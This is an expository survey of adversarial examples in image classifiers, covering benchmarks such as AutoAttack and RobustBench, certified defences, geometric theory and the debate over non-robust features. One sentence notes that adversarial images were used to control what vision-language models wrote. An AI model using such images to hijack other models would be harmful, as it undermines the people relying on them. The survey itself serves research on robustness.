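In 2020 Croce and Hein published AutoAttack, which runs four attacks with fixed settings so that the inventor of a defence cannot weaken the test by tuning it badly. An image counts towards robust accuracy only if all four attacks fail. Two are versions of PGD that adjust their own step size and use different losses. A third looks for the smallest change that alters the classifier's answer. The fourth, Square Attack, changes random square patches and keeps the changes that bring the classifier closer to an error. *Salient Information Preserving Adversarial Training Improves Clean and Robust Accuracy* (2025) notes that Square Attack needs no gradient, and gives this as a reason to trust that masked gradients have not inflated a score.

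Accuracy can be much lower under AutoAttack than under a plain PGD test. One model in the catastrophic-overfitting experiments scored 51.31% under 50 steps of PGD and 42.43% under AutoAttack. *Beyond Accuracy* (2025) reports that nearly all models without adversarial training scored below 10% under AutoAttack. The paper uses a milder test because AutoAttack left too little difference between these models. It also cites complaints that AutoAttack's perturbations are easy to detect and that its results depend on image resolution.

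RobustBench, a public leaderboard, ranks defences by their accuracy against AutoAttack under fixed perturbation budgets. It excludes types of defence that mainly obstruct gradients, such as randomised classifiers. A shared ranking was useful because papers could claim a record without accounting for a higher earlier result. In October 2022, *When Adversarial Training Meets Vision Transformers* claimed the best result on ImageNet with 38.61% at 4/255, a month after *A Light Recipe to Train Robust Vision Transformers* had reported 47.60%.

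A high rank doesn't reliably predict how a model will do against other attacks. *RobustBlack* (2024) tested leading models against black-box attacks, in which the attacker has no access to the model's weights. These attacks are usually much weaker. Two of them fooled four of the top networks on about 1% of images or fewer, while AutoAttack succeeded on 26–28%. But the model that best withstood AutoAttack did worse than the other top models against black-box attacks. It combined a robust network with an ordinary one, and black-box attackers often craft their images on ordinary networks.

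### A guarantee from added noise

A certified defence, unlike one tested only by attacks, comes with a proof that no change below a certain size can alter the answer. The best-known method for large networks is randomized smoothing, for which Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter proved a tight bound in 2019. The classifier makes many copies of an image, adds different Gaussian noise to each, labels them all, and answers with the most common label. Suppose the top label has probability p_A under this noise and the next most common has p_B. The answer then cannot change within an ℓ2 distance of

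R = (σ/2) (Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B))

Here σ is the standard deviation of the noise, and Φ⁻¹(p) is the value that a standard normal variable stays below with probability p. The proof relies on the fact that when an attacker changes an image slightly, the noisy copies of the new image mostly cover the same points as those of the original, so the share of copies given each label can change only by a limited amount.

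With σ = 0.25, p_A = 90% and p_B = 10%, the two values of Φ⁻¹ are 1.28 and −1.28, and R is 0.32. On a CIFAR-10 image, this radius rules out every attack that changes each pixel value by at most about 1.5 steps out of 255. The usual budget of eight steps allows an ℓ2 distance of up to 1.74. Certifying that distance at the same probabilities would require a σ of about 1.36, which is more than the noise that made MNIST digits hardly readable.

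Another limit is that the classifier can only estimate p_A by sampling, so the guarantee holds with a chosen confidence, such as 99.9%, and each answer may take thousands of runs of the network. The proof guarantees only that the answer will stay the same, so a wrong answer can be certified too. But unlike a score on AutoAttack, a certificate covers attacks that nobody has invented yet, provided they stay within the radius.

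### The best results so far

In July 2026 Bunzel listed the leading RobustBench model for each dataset and budget. CIFAR-100 has images the same size as those in CIFAR-10, but in a hundred classes.

| Images | Budget | Robust accuracy | Accuracy on unaltered images | Best ordinary model, unaltered images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | ℓ∞, 8/255 | 75.28% | 93.6% | 99.50% |
| CIFAR-10 | ℓ2, 0.5 | 87.28% | 95.51% | 99.50% |
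| CIFAR-100 | ℓ∞, 8/255 | 44.78% | 75.13% | 96.08% |
| ImageNet | ℓ∞, 4/255 | 62.12% | 78.80% | 91.00% |

All four leaders use a method from *MeanSparse* (2024), which takes an adversarially trained network and blocks small variations of each internal feature around its average. The newest models on the leaderboard date from 2024, so better ones may exist elsewhere. In *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026) confirmed a similar ImageNet figure of 62.3% for Swin-L without the MeanSparse method. Their sample of 1,000 images leaves a sampling error of about 1.5 percentage points.

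Robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 has risen from 45.8% in 2017 to 75.28%. The real gain is probably slightly larger, because the 2017 figure comes from PGD alone and AutoAttack would likely lower it. Most of the rise had come by 2023, when Wang and colleagues reached 70.69% using large numbers of synthetic training images. The ImageNet record has also risen, from under 50% in 2022. But the best CIFAR-10 model still misclassifies about a quarter of the test images under attack, even though the perturbations are too small to visibly change most of them.

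### Larger networks, and people on the same images

Bartoldson and colleagues asked whether more computation would close this gap. They trained networks of 6 to 316 million parameters on 5 to 100 million synthetic CIFAR-10 images, and fitted the loss with a formula that researchers also use for language models:

L(N, D) = A/N^α + B/D^β + E

N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training images. The first two terms shrink as the network and the dataset grow, but E does not. In the full version, B and E also depend on how realistic the synthetic images are.

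The fit suggested that earlier record-holders had trained networks that were too large on too few images. A network of 79 million parameters then beat the previous record, set by a network of 267 million, by about a percentage point with the same amount of training computation. The largest run reached 73.71% accuracy on perturbed images and 93.68% on unaltered ones. But the fitted curve levels off near 90% even with perfect synthetic data, and getting there would take about 10³⁰ arithmetic operations, or some 3,000 years on 25,000 of the fastest chips of the time. That estimate extends the curve roughly eight or nine powers of ten beyond any of the training runs, so the exact figure is very uncertain. For ImageNet, *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (2025) cites work in which larger models also generally had higher robust accuracy.

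To estimate human accuracy, three members of the research team classified the 2,629 attacked images that the best network had misclassified. They averaged about 64% correct, roughly 25 percentage points lower than on the unaltered versions. If they had classified the other 7,371 images perfectly, their overall accuracy would be 90.46%, close to the level at which the curve flattens.

The researchers judged 727 of the images invalid because the original label no longer fitted what people could see, and some had become ambiguous. In 39% of the invalid images, most of the people made the same mistake as the network; a picture of a horse, for example, might now show something else. Without the invalid images, the network's accuracy rises to 79.49% and estimated human accuracy to 96.46%.

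The human score comes from only three colleagues, and the attack targeted the network rather than people. Images optimised against human vision might lower the human score as well. Still, the study gives good reason to doubt that 100% is attainable on this test, since even a perturbation budget of 8/255 can change what a 32-by-32-pixel picture shows. Invalid images do not account for the remaining gap of about 17 points between the network and people.

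### Vision-language models

Bartoldson and colleagues also tested GPT-4, a vision-language model (a system that answers questions about pictures in words), on the same 2,629 perturbed images. It classified 44.12% correctly without any training for the task. On the same generous assumption about the remaining images, its accuracy would be 85.31%, compared with the network's 73.71%.

This doesn't show that GPT-4 is more robust than the network, because every image was selected for making the network fail, while GPT-4 faced only errors that transferred. An attack using GPT-4's own gradients could do far more damage, but computing them requires the model's weights, which OpenAI has not released. Newer models have since replaced GPT-4 and may recognise more or fewer of these images. When a vision-language model's weights are public, an attacker can compute an image against it directly. In 2023,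 Bailey and colleagues used such images to control what models wrote.

### Changes outside the budget

Robust accuracy can fall quickly when an attacker exceeds the perturbation budget used in training. Mądry and colleagues' MNIST network resisted perturbations up to 0.3 well, but its accuracy dropped sharply just past that point. Training with a larger budget only partly solves this. In *Time-Efficient Evaluation and Enhancement of Adversarial Robustness in Deep Neural Networks* (2025), small CIFAR-10 networks, each trained with PGD and tested at its training budget, had a robust accuracy of 46.95% at 8/255 but only 11.48% at 32/255.

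Other changes hardly alter a picture for a viewer but are large in every ℓp norm. Shifting a photograph by a few pixels, or rotating it slightly, changes many pixel values substantially. *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* cites experiments in which such shifts and rotations fooled leading classifiers. In another experiment, changing hue and saturation but not brightness cut the accuracy of convolutional networks on CIFAR-10 to below 10%. People can still recognise a frog that has been recoloured purple, but the colour change exceeds an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255.

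## Mathematical arguments linking ordinary errors to adversarial ones

### How far away a flat boundary lies

Ford and colleagues claim that if a model misclassifies some noisy copies of a photograph, it will also misclassify images very close to the original. To support this, they calculate how close the nearest error would be if the boundary between right and wrong answers were flat.

Take a correctly classified image x₀ and a linear classifier, whose errors all lie behind a flat surface at distance d. Add Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to every pixel value. Only the part of the noise that points straight at the surface matters, because a shift parallel to the surface brings the image no closer to it. That part is a single number with mean 0 and standard deviation σ, however many pixels the image has. The classifier errs when this number exceeds d, so its error rate is

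μ = P(σZ > d) = Φ(−d/σ)

where Z is a standard normal variable and Φ(t) is the probability that Z stays below t. Solving for the distance gives

d = −σΦ⁻¹(μ)

With σ = 0.1 and an error rate of 1%, Φ⁻¹(μ) is −2.33, so the nearest error is 0.23 away.

This formula does not include the number of pixel values, n, but the noise typically moves the image a distance of σ√n. In three dimensions that is 0.17, less than the distance to the nearest error. In the 3,072 dimensions of a CIFAR-10 image it is 5.54, or 24 times that distance. A classifier can therefore be right on 99% of visibly grainy copies of a picture and still fail on a copy that looks unchanged. Goodfellow and colleagues described this effect in 2014, and the formula relates it to a measurable error rate.

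Ford and colleagues also give a geometric picture. In high dimensions, nearly all the noisy copies lie close to the surface of a sphere of radius σ√n around x₀, and the flat boundary cuts a cap off this sphere. A plane that cuts off 1% of the surface of a three-dimensional sphere lies 98% of the way from the centre to the edge. In 3,072 dimensions, almost all of the surface lies near the equator, so a plane that cuts off 1% lies only 4% of the way out.

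### Real networks compared with the flat boundary

The boundary of a neural network is not flat, so the researchers checked how well the formula fits. For each test image, they found the noise level at which a network misclassified 1% of noisy copies, and used PGD to find the nearest error they could. They tested CIFAR-10 and ImageNet networks with ordinary training, others trained on noisy images, and Mądry and colleagues' adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network. Most of the results lay near the line the formula predicts. They conclude that adversarial examples are no closer than one would expect from the error rate in noise, and that explaining them doesn't require assuming a strangely shaped boundary.

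The fit is rougher for individual images. With noise of σ = 0.08, an ImageNet network labelled 0.1% of the noisy copies of a panda photograph "miniature poodle". The formula gives a distance of 0.246 to the nearest such error, and a targeted attack found one at 0.189. But an attack that accepted any wrong label found an image labelled "indri", a kind of lemur, at only 0.024. A flat boundary that close would put 38% of the noisy copies on the wrong side. So either the network labels many of the noisy copies "indri", or its boundary bulges towards the photograph at that point.

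The adversarially trained network deviated most from the line, with errors farther away than its noise error rate predicted. This can happen when the errors curve around an image instead of lying behind a flat surface. In an extreme case, a classifier could be right everywhere within a distance of 5 from x₀ and wrong everywhere beyond it. Noise with σ = 0.1 moves almost every copy of a CIFAR-10 image farther than 5, so the classifier would misclassify nearly all of them even though no error is near the clean image. Errors in noise therefore do not prove that a clean image has errors close by, and the argument for clean images depends on how closely the measurements fit the line.

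### What the isoperimetric inequality proves

Ford and colleagues have a proof for the noisy images. It uses the Gaussian isoperimetric inequality, a relative of the old result that a disc has the shortest boundary of all shapes with a given area. The Gaussian version uses probability instead of area. If every set that a noisy image hits with probability μ is extended by a distance ε in all directions, the set whose probability grows least is a half-space, meaning everything on one side of a flat surface.

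It follows that if a classifier misclassifies a share μ < 1/2 of the noisy copies of an image, the median distance from a noisy copy to the nearest error is at most −σΦ⁻¹(μ). The linear formula gives the same distance, but here it is an upper limit for any classifier. If the error rate is 1% at σ = 0.1, at least half of the noisy copies lie within 0.23 of an error. A different architecture or training method can raise this limit only by making fewer errors in noise.

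The theorem concerns distance from the noisy copies, so it is consistent with the classifier that errs only at distances greater than 5 from the clean image. For that classifier, the median distance from a noisy copy to an error is zero.

To test how close real networks were to the limit set by the inequality, the researchers attacked 1,000 noisy copies of each test image. All five networks were close to it. Adversarial training had increased the distances on CIFAR-10 mainly by reducing errors in noise, as the inequality requires. Much larger distances would require a far lower error rate. With noise of σ = 0.6, for example, the median distance could exceed 5 only if the error rate fell below 10⁻¹⁵.

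### Training on noise

If the two kinds of error are linked in this way, a network that learns to handle noise should also become harder to attack. Ford and colleagues trained networks on images with added Gaussian noise and found that they became moderately more resistant to attacks, though adversarial training helped more. They also tested CIFAR-10 networks on Hendrycks and Dietterich's corruptions. The table gives accuracy averaged over five levels of severity.

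| Training | All corruptions | Shot noise | Glass blur | Fog | Contrast |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 76.3% | 59.3% | 51.1% | 90.4% | 92.2% |
| Adversarial | 80.9% | 82.8% | 80.2% | 72.7% | 77.0% |
| Gaussian noise, σ up to 0.1 | 81.2% | 91.8% | 79.6% | 71.5% | 58.9% |

Both methods greatly improved accuracy on images with noise and glass blur but reduced it on images with fog and low contrast, which change a picture's broad shading more than its fine detail. At the most severe contrast level, accuracy was 85.7% with ordinary training, 55.3% with adversarial training and 19.4% with noise training. These results support a link between adversarial examples and noise, but not between adversarial examples and corruptions in general.

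Training on noise gave only narrow protection, even against noise. An ImageNet network trained this way classified 57% of images correctly under the most severe Gaussian noise, but only 10% when tested on the published files, to which JPEG compression had added faint artefacts. Networks trained on noise also still made errors on noisy images. A CIFAR-10 network trained and tested with noise at σ = 0.15 was 99.9% accurate on its training images but 77.5% accurate on test images.

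Ford and colleagues point out that measuring errors in noise is still a useful check on new defences because it takes far less computation than a serious attack. They tested several published ImageNet defences that attackers had already broken, including JPEG compression and random resizing, and none improved accuracy in Gaussian noise. But the check would also have rejected Mądry and colleagues' MNIST network, which resists small ℓ∞ changes well. In noise of σ = 0.3, it classified only 78.2% of digits correctly, compared with 96.9% for an ordinary network. Mądry and colleagues' network appears to have learned to push each pixel towards black or white, which cancels small changes and violates the assumption that the boundary is nearly flat.

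### Errors on concentric spheres

A proof about clean inputs needs an exact description of the data, which nobody has for photographs. *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples* (Gilmer, Metz and colleagues, 2018), also known as *Adversarial Spheres*, introduces a synthetic dataset that can be described exactly. Each input is a random point on one of two concentric spheres, with radii 1 and 1.3, and the classifier has to tell which sphere the point is on.

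They trained a network with two hidden layers on 50 million such points in 500 dimensions. The network made no errors on 20 million test points. They then attacked it with a version of PGD that returns to the same sphere after every step, so the altered point is still valid data with the same correct label. The attack found errors at an average distance of 0.18 from random points on the inner sphere. By comparison, the closest two of 10,000 random points on that sphere were 1.25 apart. In fewer than 100 dimensions, the attack found no errors.

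Gilmer and colleagues explain this by concentration of measure, the tendency of almost all points in a high-dimensional space to lie close to any set that isn't extremely small. Their theorem states that if a classifier is right on a share p of the inner sphere, where p is at least one half, the average distance to the nearest error is at most of the order of

Φ⁻¹(p)/√n

For a classifier with 99% accuracy in 500 dimensions, the average distance to the nearest error can be at most about 0.10. Reducing the error rate to one in ten million raises this limit only to 0.23. As on the sphere of noisy copies, errors are farthest from the other points when they form a single cap, and in high dimensions even a small cap reaches almost to the equator. Networks of three very different designs came close to the limit. On these data, a classifier can become much more robust only by making far fewer ordinary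 errors.

The theorem applies only to classifiers that make some errors, and on this task a classifier can avoid errors entirely. A simpler network, which sums the squares of its hidden units, learned a perfect boundary when it had unlimited training data. When trained on a million points, it again made no errors in 20 million tests, but most of the 500 coefficients that shape its boundary were wrong. The errors in the coefficients averaged out on typical points, but the network still misclassified points chosen adversarially. *A Spectral View of Adversarially Robust Features* (2018) describes another robust solution, based on the distances between points. Two random points on a sphere of radius r are nearly always about r√2 apart, so points on the inner sphere are closer together than points on the outer one, and a small perturbation hardly changes these distances.

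### Whether photographs force such errors

Gilmer and colleagues tested whether the argument carries over to handwritten digits and found that it largely does not. Unlike points on a sphere, MNIST images vary much more in some directions than in others. The researchers constructed a set of errors at the far end of the direction in which the digits vary most. This set contains 1% of digits and lies at an average distance of 6.59 from the digits. For an ordinary convolutional network that misclassified 0.7% of digits, the average distance to an error was only 1.3. The network's error rate therefore did not force its errors to be so close, and adversarial training could move them farther away without first improving ordinary accuracy.

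Human vision is another reason to doubt that such errors are inevitable, because people misclassify some ordinary photographs without being fooled by changes too slight for them to notice. If any ordinary error rate forced errors to lie that close to most photographs, it would do so for people too. Two facts weaken this objection without refuting it. Human perception defines which changes are too small to notice, so some of people's immunity comes from the definition. Researchers also have no gradients with which to search for the nearest human error.

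*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, similarly concludes that concentration alone probably does not fully explain adversarial examples in practice. Photographs may lie close to a structured, lower-dimensional surface, where the results for spheres need not hold.

### Convolutional networks with random weights

A newer theorem does not require a description of the data, but it makes strong assumptions about the network. In *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations*, Daniely and Mehalel (2026) consider a convolutional network that answers yes or no according to the sign of its output. They fix an input and draw the network's weights at random. With a probability of at least 95%, a single gradient step of bounded length then reverses the answer. If the input x has d values and most are not close to zero, the step has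 an ℓ2 size of order ‖x‖/√d. This is essentially the smallest change that could work, and it shrinks toward zero relative to the length of x as d grows.

The proof, in simplified form, combines three facts, each of which holds with high probability:

1. The output at the chosen input is no larger than some constant a.
2. The gradient of the output there is at least some constant C.
3. Within a distance of 2a/C, the gradient changes by at most C/3, so it remains at least 2C/3.

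Following the gradient downhill for a distance of 2a/C therefore lowers the output by at least 2a/C × 2C/3 = 4a/3. This is more than a, so the output must change sign.

Earlier proofs of this kind covered fully connected networks, and one from 2025 covered convolutional networks but allowed larger perturbations. Daniely and Mehalel assume a fixed number of layers, each not much wider than the one before, and a smooth activation function. The smoothness assumption excludes the standard ReLU function, which has a kink at zero, though they expect the result to hold for it too.

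"Most" in the title refers to random draws of the weights, before any training. The theorem shows that these networks start out sensitive to small changes and that training would have to remove this sensitivity. Adversarial training does remove much of it, so the theorem does not extend to trained networks in general. The theorem also does not derive adversarial errors from ordinary ones, because an untrained network's answers are arbitrary.

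### Searching among images the data could contain

In the spheres example, the network's errors lie within the data distribution, but many researchers suspect that adversarial photographs fool networks because they lie off the data manifold, the set of images that the process behind the data can produce. Nobody can say exactly which photographs belong to that set, so two groups built image collections whose manifolds they knew exactly, and got apparently opposite results.

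Kindermans and Staats (2022), in *When adversarial examples are excusable*, trained classifiers to decide whether a squiggle crosses itself. In their main dataset, a program draws each squiggle from a list of 1,200 numbers, and it can compute the correct label for any squiggle. They trained a ResNet-34, a mid-sized network, on 66 million images of 60 by 60 pixels, and it classified 98.75% of test images correctly. Attacking the pixels with changes of at most 0.15 in ℓ2 norm, which are very hard to see, reduced accuracy to 12.86%. They then attacked the 1,200 numbers instead, so that every altered image was still a squiggle the program could have drawn, and recomputed the label each time. The most effective version of this attack left accuracy at 94.8%.

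In a second experiment, they left the pixel attack unrestricted and added copies of the training images with Gaussian noise (σ = 0.08) to the training set. Accuracy under the same attack rose from 12.86% to 92.84%. This fits Ford and colleagues' formula. If a flat boundary lay within 0.15 of an image, the model would misclassify at least 3% of the image's noisy copies, and training on those copies penalises such errors. The remaining errors were mostly on squiggles that people also find hard, close to the point where the correct label changes. Kindermans and Staats call these mistakes excusable.

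Kindermans and Staats doubt that noise training would succeed as well on photographs. It had worked much less well for Ford and colleagues on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. When Kindermans and Staats doubled the width and height of the squiggle images and allowed the same change per pixel, accuracy under attack with noise training fell to 88.52%. Their training set was also about 55 times the size of ImageNet and had perfect labels.

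Madan, Sasaki and colleagues (2025), in *In-Distribution Adversarial Attacks on Object Recognition Models Using Gradient-Free Search*, looked for errors in computer-generated pictures of objects. They trained networks on half a million pictures with randomly chosen camera and light settings. Their search program started from a correctly classified picture, tried slightly different settings, kept those that most reduced the network's confidence in the right answer, and repeated. It stayed within the range of settings used in training. It found an error in over 71% of cases by moving the camera and in 42% by changing the lighting.

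These results are for ResNet18, a small network. An earlier version of the paper, *Adversarial examples within the training distribution* (2021), reports rates of 45% to 86% for the camera and 25% to 65% for lighting across seven networks. For ResNet18, the average change was 1.83% of the range of camera positions and 6.52% for lighting.

Much of the disagreement comes from how accurate the classifiers were before any search. The squiggle network misclassified about one test image in 80, but ResNet18 misclassified one in four of the rendered pictures. If those errors were independent, ten random tries would find at least one 94% of the time. Errors on neighbouring pictures are not independent, so the true chance is lower, but a high success rate is much less surprising for such a network than for one with nearly perfect accuracy. Rendering is slow, so the researchers started each search from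 a sample of only 20 pictures, which they repeated ten times.

The two groups also mean different things by a small change. Moving a camera slightly, like shifting or rotating a photograph, can change the pixels by more than a usual perturbation budget allows. The failures Madan and colleagues found are closer to the alligator that ResNet-50 misclassified in successive frames than to the ostrich pictures. Their result shows that a classifier can fail on a slightly different view that is still within its training distribution. It does not show that images altered by the tiny pixel changes of ordinary attacks stay within that distribution, and for squiggles nearly all of the altered images fell outside it.

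Low accuracy cannot explain all adversarial errors. Madan and colleagues also trained networks to separate two groups of random points in non-overlapping boxes, with over 99% accuracy. Until the training set became very large, their search found errors inside the boxes from practically every starting point. The number of examples needed rose almost a hundredfold from 20 to 100 dimensions, and in 500 dimensions ten million were not enough. The search was limited mainly by the edges of the box rather than by a small distance limit, so some of the errors may have been far from where it started. But the sphere network, with an error rate too low to measure, had errors on its own data at a distance of 0.18. These two tasks show that abundant data does not always make errors both rare and mostly excusable, as it did for squiggles.

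## Experiments on what classifiers learn: texture, fine patterns and non-robust features

Ford and colleagues derive nearby errors from a network's error rate in noise. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) point out in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* that this does not explain why the network makes errors in noise at all. They propose that ordinary training rewards a network for using any pattern that predicts the label, including faint, non-robust ones. This would also explain why training on noisy images gives some protection, since noise should disrupt faint patterns more than conspicuous ones.

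### Useful features and robust features

Ilyas and colleagues define a feature as any function f that turns an image into a number, scaled to have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1 over the data. With two classes, labelled y = 1 and y = −1, a feature is useful if it tends to have the same sign as the label:

E[y · f(x)] ≥ ρ, for some ρ > 0

It is robustly useful if this still holds after an attacker has made the worst allowed change δ to every image:

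E[min_{δ ∈ S} y · f(x + δ)] ≥ γ, for some γ > 0

Suppose cats have the label 1 and dogs −1, and two features both have an average y · f(x) of 0.8. One responds to the shape of the ears, and an attacker within the budget can lower its average only to 0.7. The other adds up a faint pattern spread over 3,072 pixel values, and the attacker can lower its average to −1.2. Both help equally on ordinary photographs, so nothing in ordinary training favours the ear feature. Under attack, the second feature favours the wrong class, which makes this useful feature non-robust.

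The paper works this out exactly for two classes that each form a Gaussian cloud of points. A classifier fitted to such data measures distance relative to the cloud's spread, so a tiny step counts as a large change in any direction where the data hardly vary. The attacker's ℓ2 limit is the same in every direction, so the narrow directions are the easiest to exploit. For a given total variance, attacks do the least damage when the cloud is equally wide in every direction. Adversarial training makes the classifier behave as if the cloud were rounder than it is.

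### Training on images that look mislabelled

To test whether real photographs contain such features, Ilyas and colleagues changed the training images but not the training method. They first tried to build a version of CIFAR-10 that contained only the features that an adversarially trained network uses. For each training image, they took another image at random and changed its pixels until the network's last internal layer responded to it almost as it did to the first image. They gave the result the first image's label. The random image's other features were unrelated to that label, so learning them would not help a new network predict it. For comparison, they repeated the procedure with an ordinary network.

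| Training images | Training method | Unaltered test images | Attack, ℓ2 budget 0.25 | Attack, ℓ2 budget 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Ordinary | 95.25% | 4.49% | 0.0% |
| Original | Adversarial | 90.83% | 82.48% | 70.90% |
| Rebuilt from a robust network's features | Ordinary | 85.40% | 48.20% | 21.85% |
| Rebuilt from an ordinary network's features | Ordinary | 87.68% | 0.82% | 0.0% |

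Training on these images thus let a network classify nearly half of the test images correctly at the smaller budget, even though its training included no attacks. The protection is much weaker than that of adversarial training, and it disappears at larger budgets. When Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiment with ℓ∞ attacks in *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*, accuracy was 42.2% at 3/255 but 2.0% at 8/255, compared with 61.6% at 8/255 for an adversarially trained network. They then rebuilt the images again from the new network's features. The results looked like those made from an ordinary network, which suggests that the new network had gone back to using non-robust features, and that a training set can encourage robust features without forcing a network to use them.

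The second experiment has drawn more attention. It went as follows for CIFAR-10:

1. Train an ordinary classifier.
2. Take a training image, for example of a cat, and choose a different class, such as "deer".
3. Run PGD for 100 steps to make the classifier answer "deer", with an ℓ2 budget of 0.5.
4. Save the altered picture, which still looks like a cat, with the label "deer".
5. Train a new network on nothing but such pictures, and test it on unaltered photographs with their correct labels.

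The labels in the training set look wrong to a person. Yet when the researchers chose the new classes at random, the network classified 63.3% of the unaltered test images correctly, compared with 10% for guessing. On a reduced version of ImageNet with nine broad classes, such as dogs, birds and insects, it reached 87.9%.

In a harder version, every cat was relabelled "deer", every deer "dog", and so on through the classes. A network that learned what people see in these pictures would call the cats in the test set deer and get almost every image wrong. Accuracy was still 43.7% on CIFAR-10 and 64.4% on the reduced ImageNet. The perturbations must therefore have contained something that also occurs in real photographs of deer, because the second network would have learned nothing useful if they had only exploited quirks of the first classifier. Crawford and colleagues got similar results on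 CIFAR-10, with 62.0% for random classes and 33.4% for the fixed order.

### Why perturbations transfer

If the patterns are properties of the data, any network trained on similar data is likely to learn them, and a perturbation that reverses them for one network will reverse them for others. This would explain why, in a 2013 experiment, networks trained on separate halves of MNIST misclassified so many of the same adversarial examples.

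Ilyas and colleagues tested the idea by training five network architectures on the cat-to-deer images, which they had made with a ResNet-50. The ResNet-50's adversarial examples more often fooled the architectures that scored higher on ordinary test images. Five architectures provide only modest evidence of a correlation, but an experiment designed to show that adversarial examples need not contain features at all soon added a sixth data point.

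### Replies and later tests

In August 2019 the online journal Distill published a set of comments on the paper. In one of them, *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, Nakkiran (2019) tried to build perturbations that exploit only one network's quirks. He attacked a ResNet-18 with a modified PGD. Each step moved the image towards the wrong class for the target network and towards the correct class for ten other ResNet-18s trained from different random starting weights. At an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255, the attack fooled its target on 98.6% of images. On a newly trained network, it produced the intended wrong answer on only 0.8%, compared with 52.1% for ordinary PGD.

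He then repeated the mislabelled-training experiment with these images. The new network classified 2.5% of ordinary test images correctly and assigned 75.9% of them to the next class in the list. It had learned to call cats deer, as a person taught with the same labels would have. So adversarial examples without useful features exist, and an attacker who looks for them can find them easily.

Nakkiran also gave an example in which the data contain no fragile pattern. The task is to tell all-black images from all-white ones, with slight pixel noise and wrong labels on 10% of the images. A simple classifier can withstand changes of up to 0.9 per pixel value. But a ResNet-18 trained until it fit 99.9% of its 10,000 images, including the mislabeled ones, changed its answer on almost every test image after a perturbation of 0.01. Stopping after one pass through the data gave a robust network, so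 the vulnerability in this example came from overfitting.

In *Discussion and Author Responses*, Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2019) reply together to all the comments on their original paper. They say they meant to claim only that some adversarial examples come from useful features, so removing defects such as overfitting will not make the problem go away. They add that Nakkiran's images fit the team's trend line, because the images hardly transfer between networks and a new network learns hardly anything useful from them.

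"Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features" says that networks trained on the cat-to-deer images learn the hidden pattern better than the visible content. Using ordinary PGD, Nakkiran found this with an ℓ2 budget but not with an ℓ∞ budget. A network that has learned the hidden pattern gives a test image its correct label, while one that has learned the visible content gives it the next label in the list. With the ℓ2 budget, 33.2% of test images got the correct label and 27.3% the next one. With the ℓ∞ budget, the figures were 23.7% and 40.4%. Both networks still chose the correct label much more often than guessing would, so useful patterns were present, but networks do not always learn them better than the visible content.

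Another objection was that the perturbations might carry faint traces of robust features. An attacker who pushes a cat picture towards "deer" may add a slight likeness to a deer that a person could see if it were stronger. Goh (2019), in *Robust Feature Leakage*, estimated that such traces could explain at least 23.5 percentage points of an 88% accuracy in the version with random classes. Engstrom and colleagues accept this and say it is why they also used the fixed order. In that version, the visible cat always counts against the label "deer", and a trace too weak to outweigh it cannot teach the network to recognise real deer.

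In *Learning from Incorrectly Labeled Data*, Eric Wallace suggested that the second network was just copying the first. A network can learn a good deal from another model's mistakes. If a moderately accurate model labels a horse on grass as a frog because of the green background, a network trained on that label learns to associate green with frogs, which is often correct. Engstrom and colleagues agreed, but replied that the second network copies features from the first, and that this would not help it on real photographs unless the features were useful there.

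Crawford and colleagues have since tried to measure how common the two kinds of adversarial example are. For each attacked network, they train four more copies from different random starting weights and compare the copies' average output on the original and altered images. If the output hardly changes, they count the example as a bug of the attacked network. If it changes about as much as it differs between real photographs of the two classes, they conclude that the attacker has changed features of the data. For an ordinary ResNet-50 on CIFAR-10, 64.3% of successful attacks at a budget of 1/255 changed the copies' output by less than a tenth of the difference between real photographs, compared with only 0.2% at 8/255. Weak attacks therefore often exploit bugs, while attacks at the usual budget of 8/255 nearly always change features.

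The measure counts a shared weakness as a feature of the data, but four copies of one architecture could also share a flaw that comes from the architecture. Two other results still suggest that the distinction between bugs and features is real. After random flips, small rotations, crops and colour changes, 95.1% of ordinary adversarial examples kept their wrong label, but 85.7% of examples made by Nakkiran's method went back to the correct one. Sharpness-aware minimisation, a training method that looks for weights that still work when slightly disturbed, cut the share of bugs at 3/255 from 39.6% to 16.2%, but the average change needed to alter the features stayed at about three steps out of 255. Adversarial training raised that average to about 13 steps.

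How useful non-robust features are depends on how a network learns. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023), Li, Wang and colleagues rebuilt images from the features of an ordinary or a robust network, as in the first experiment, and trained networks on them without labels. One of these was a diffusion model, which learns to remove noise from images. The researchers then fitted a simple classifier to what this model had learned. On Tiny-ImageNet, a smaller version of ImageNet, non-robust features gave 14% of the accuracy achieved with unaltered images, and robust features gave 86%. With ordinary labelled training, the figures were 65% and 88%.

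Li and colleagues' experiment shows that networks rely on non-robust features partly because of how they are trained and partly because of the photographs. The result doesn't fully support their conclusion that these features are shortcuts that suit one way of learning and have little real use. A network trained without labels has to account for what takes up most of the picture, so it may ignore a faint pattern even if the pattern predicts the label well.

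### Texture and other shortcuts

Justin Gilmer and Dan Hendrycks wrote the comment most relevant to natural failures. They saw the feature account as a special case of what distribution shift researchers already accepted, that models fail on new data because they rely on superficial patterns that happened to predict the label in the old data. They cited networks that classified about half of ImageNet's test images correctly after a filter had left only the finest detail, which made the images look plain grey to people. In their view, tiny perturbations are only one way to disturb such patterns, and researchers should test many others. They also warned that adversarial training swaps one set of superficial patterns for another, as the drop in accuracy on foggy and low-contrast images suggests.

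Engstrom and colleagues agreed that ℓp perturbations are a very small part of what a model should withstand, and welcomed the filtered images as more evidence that networks use patterns people cannot see. So the two sides largely agreed on the cause but disagreed about whether an ℓp budget is a good starting point for a remedy.

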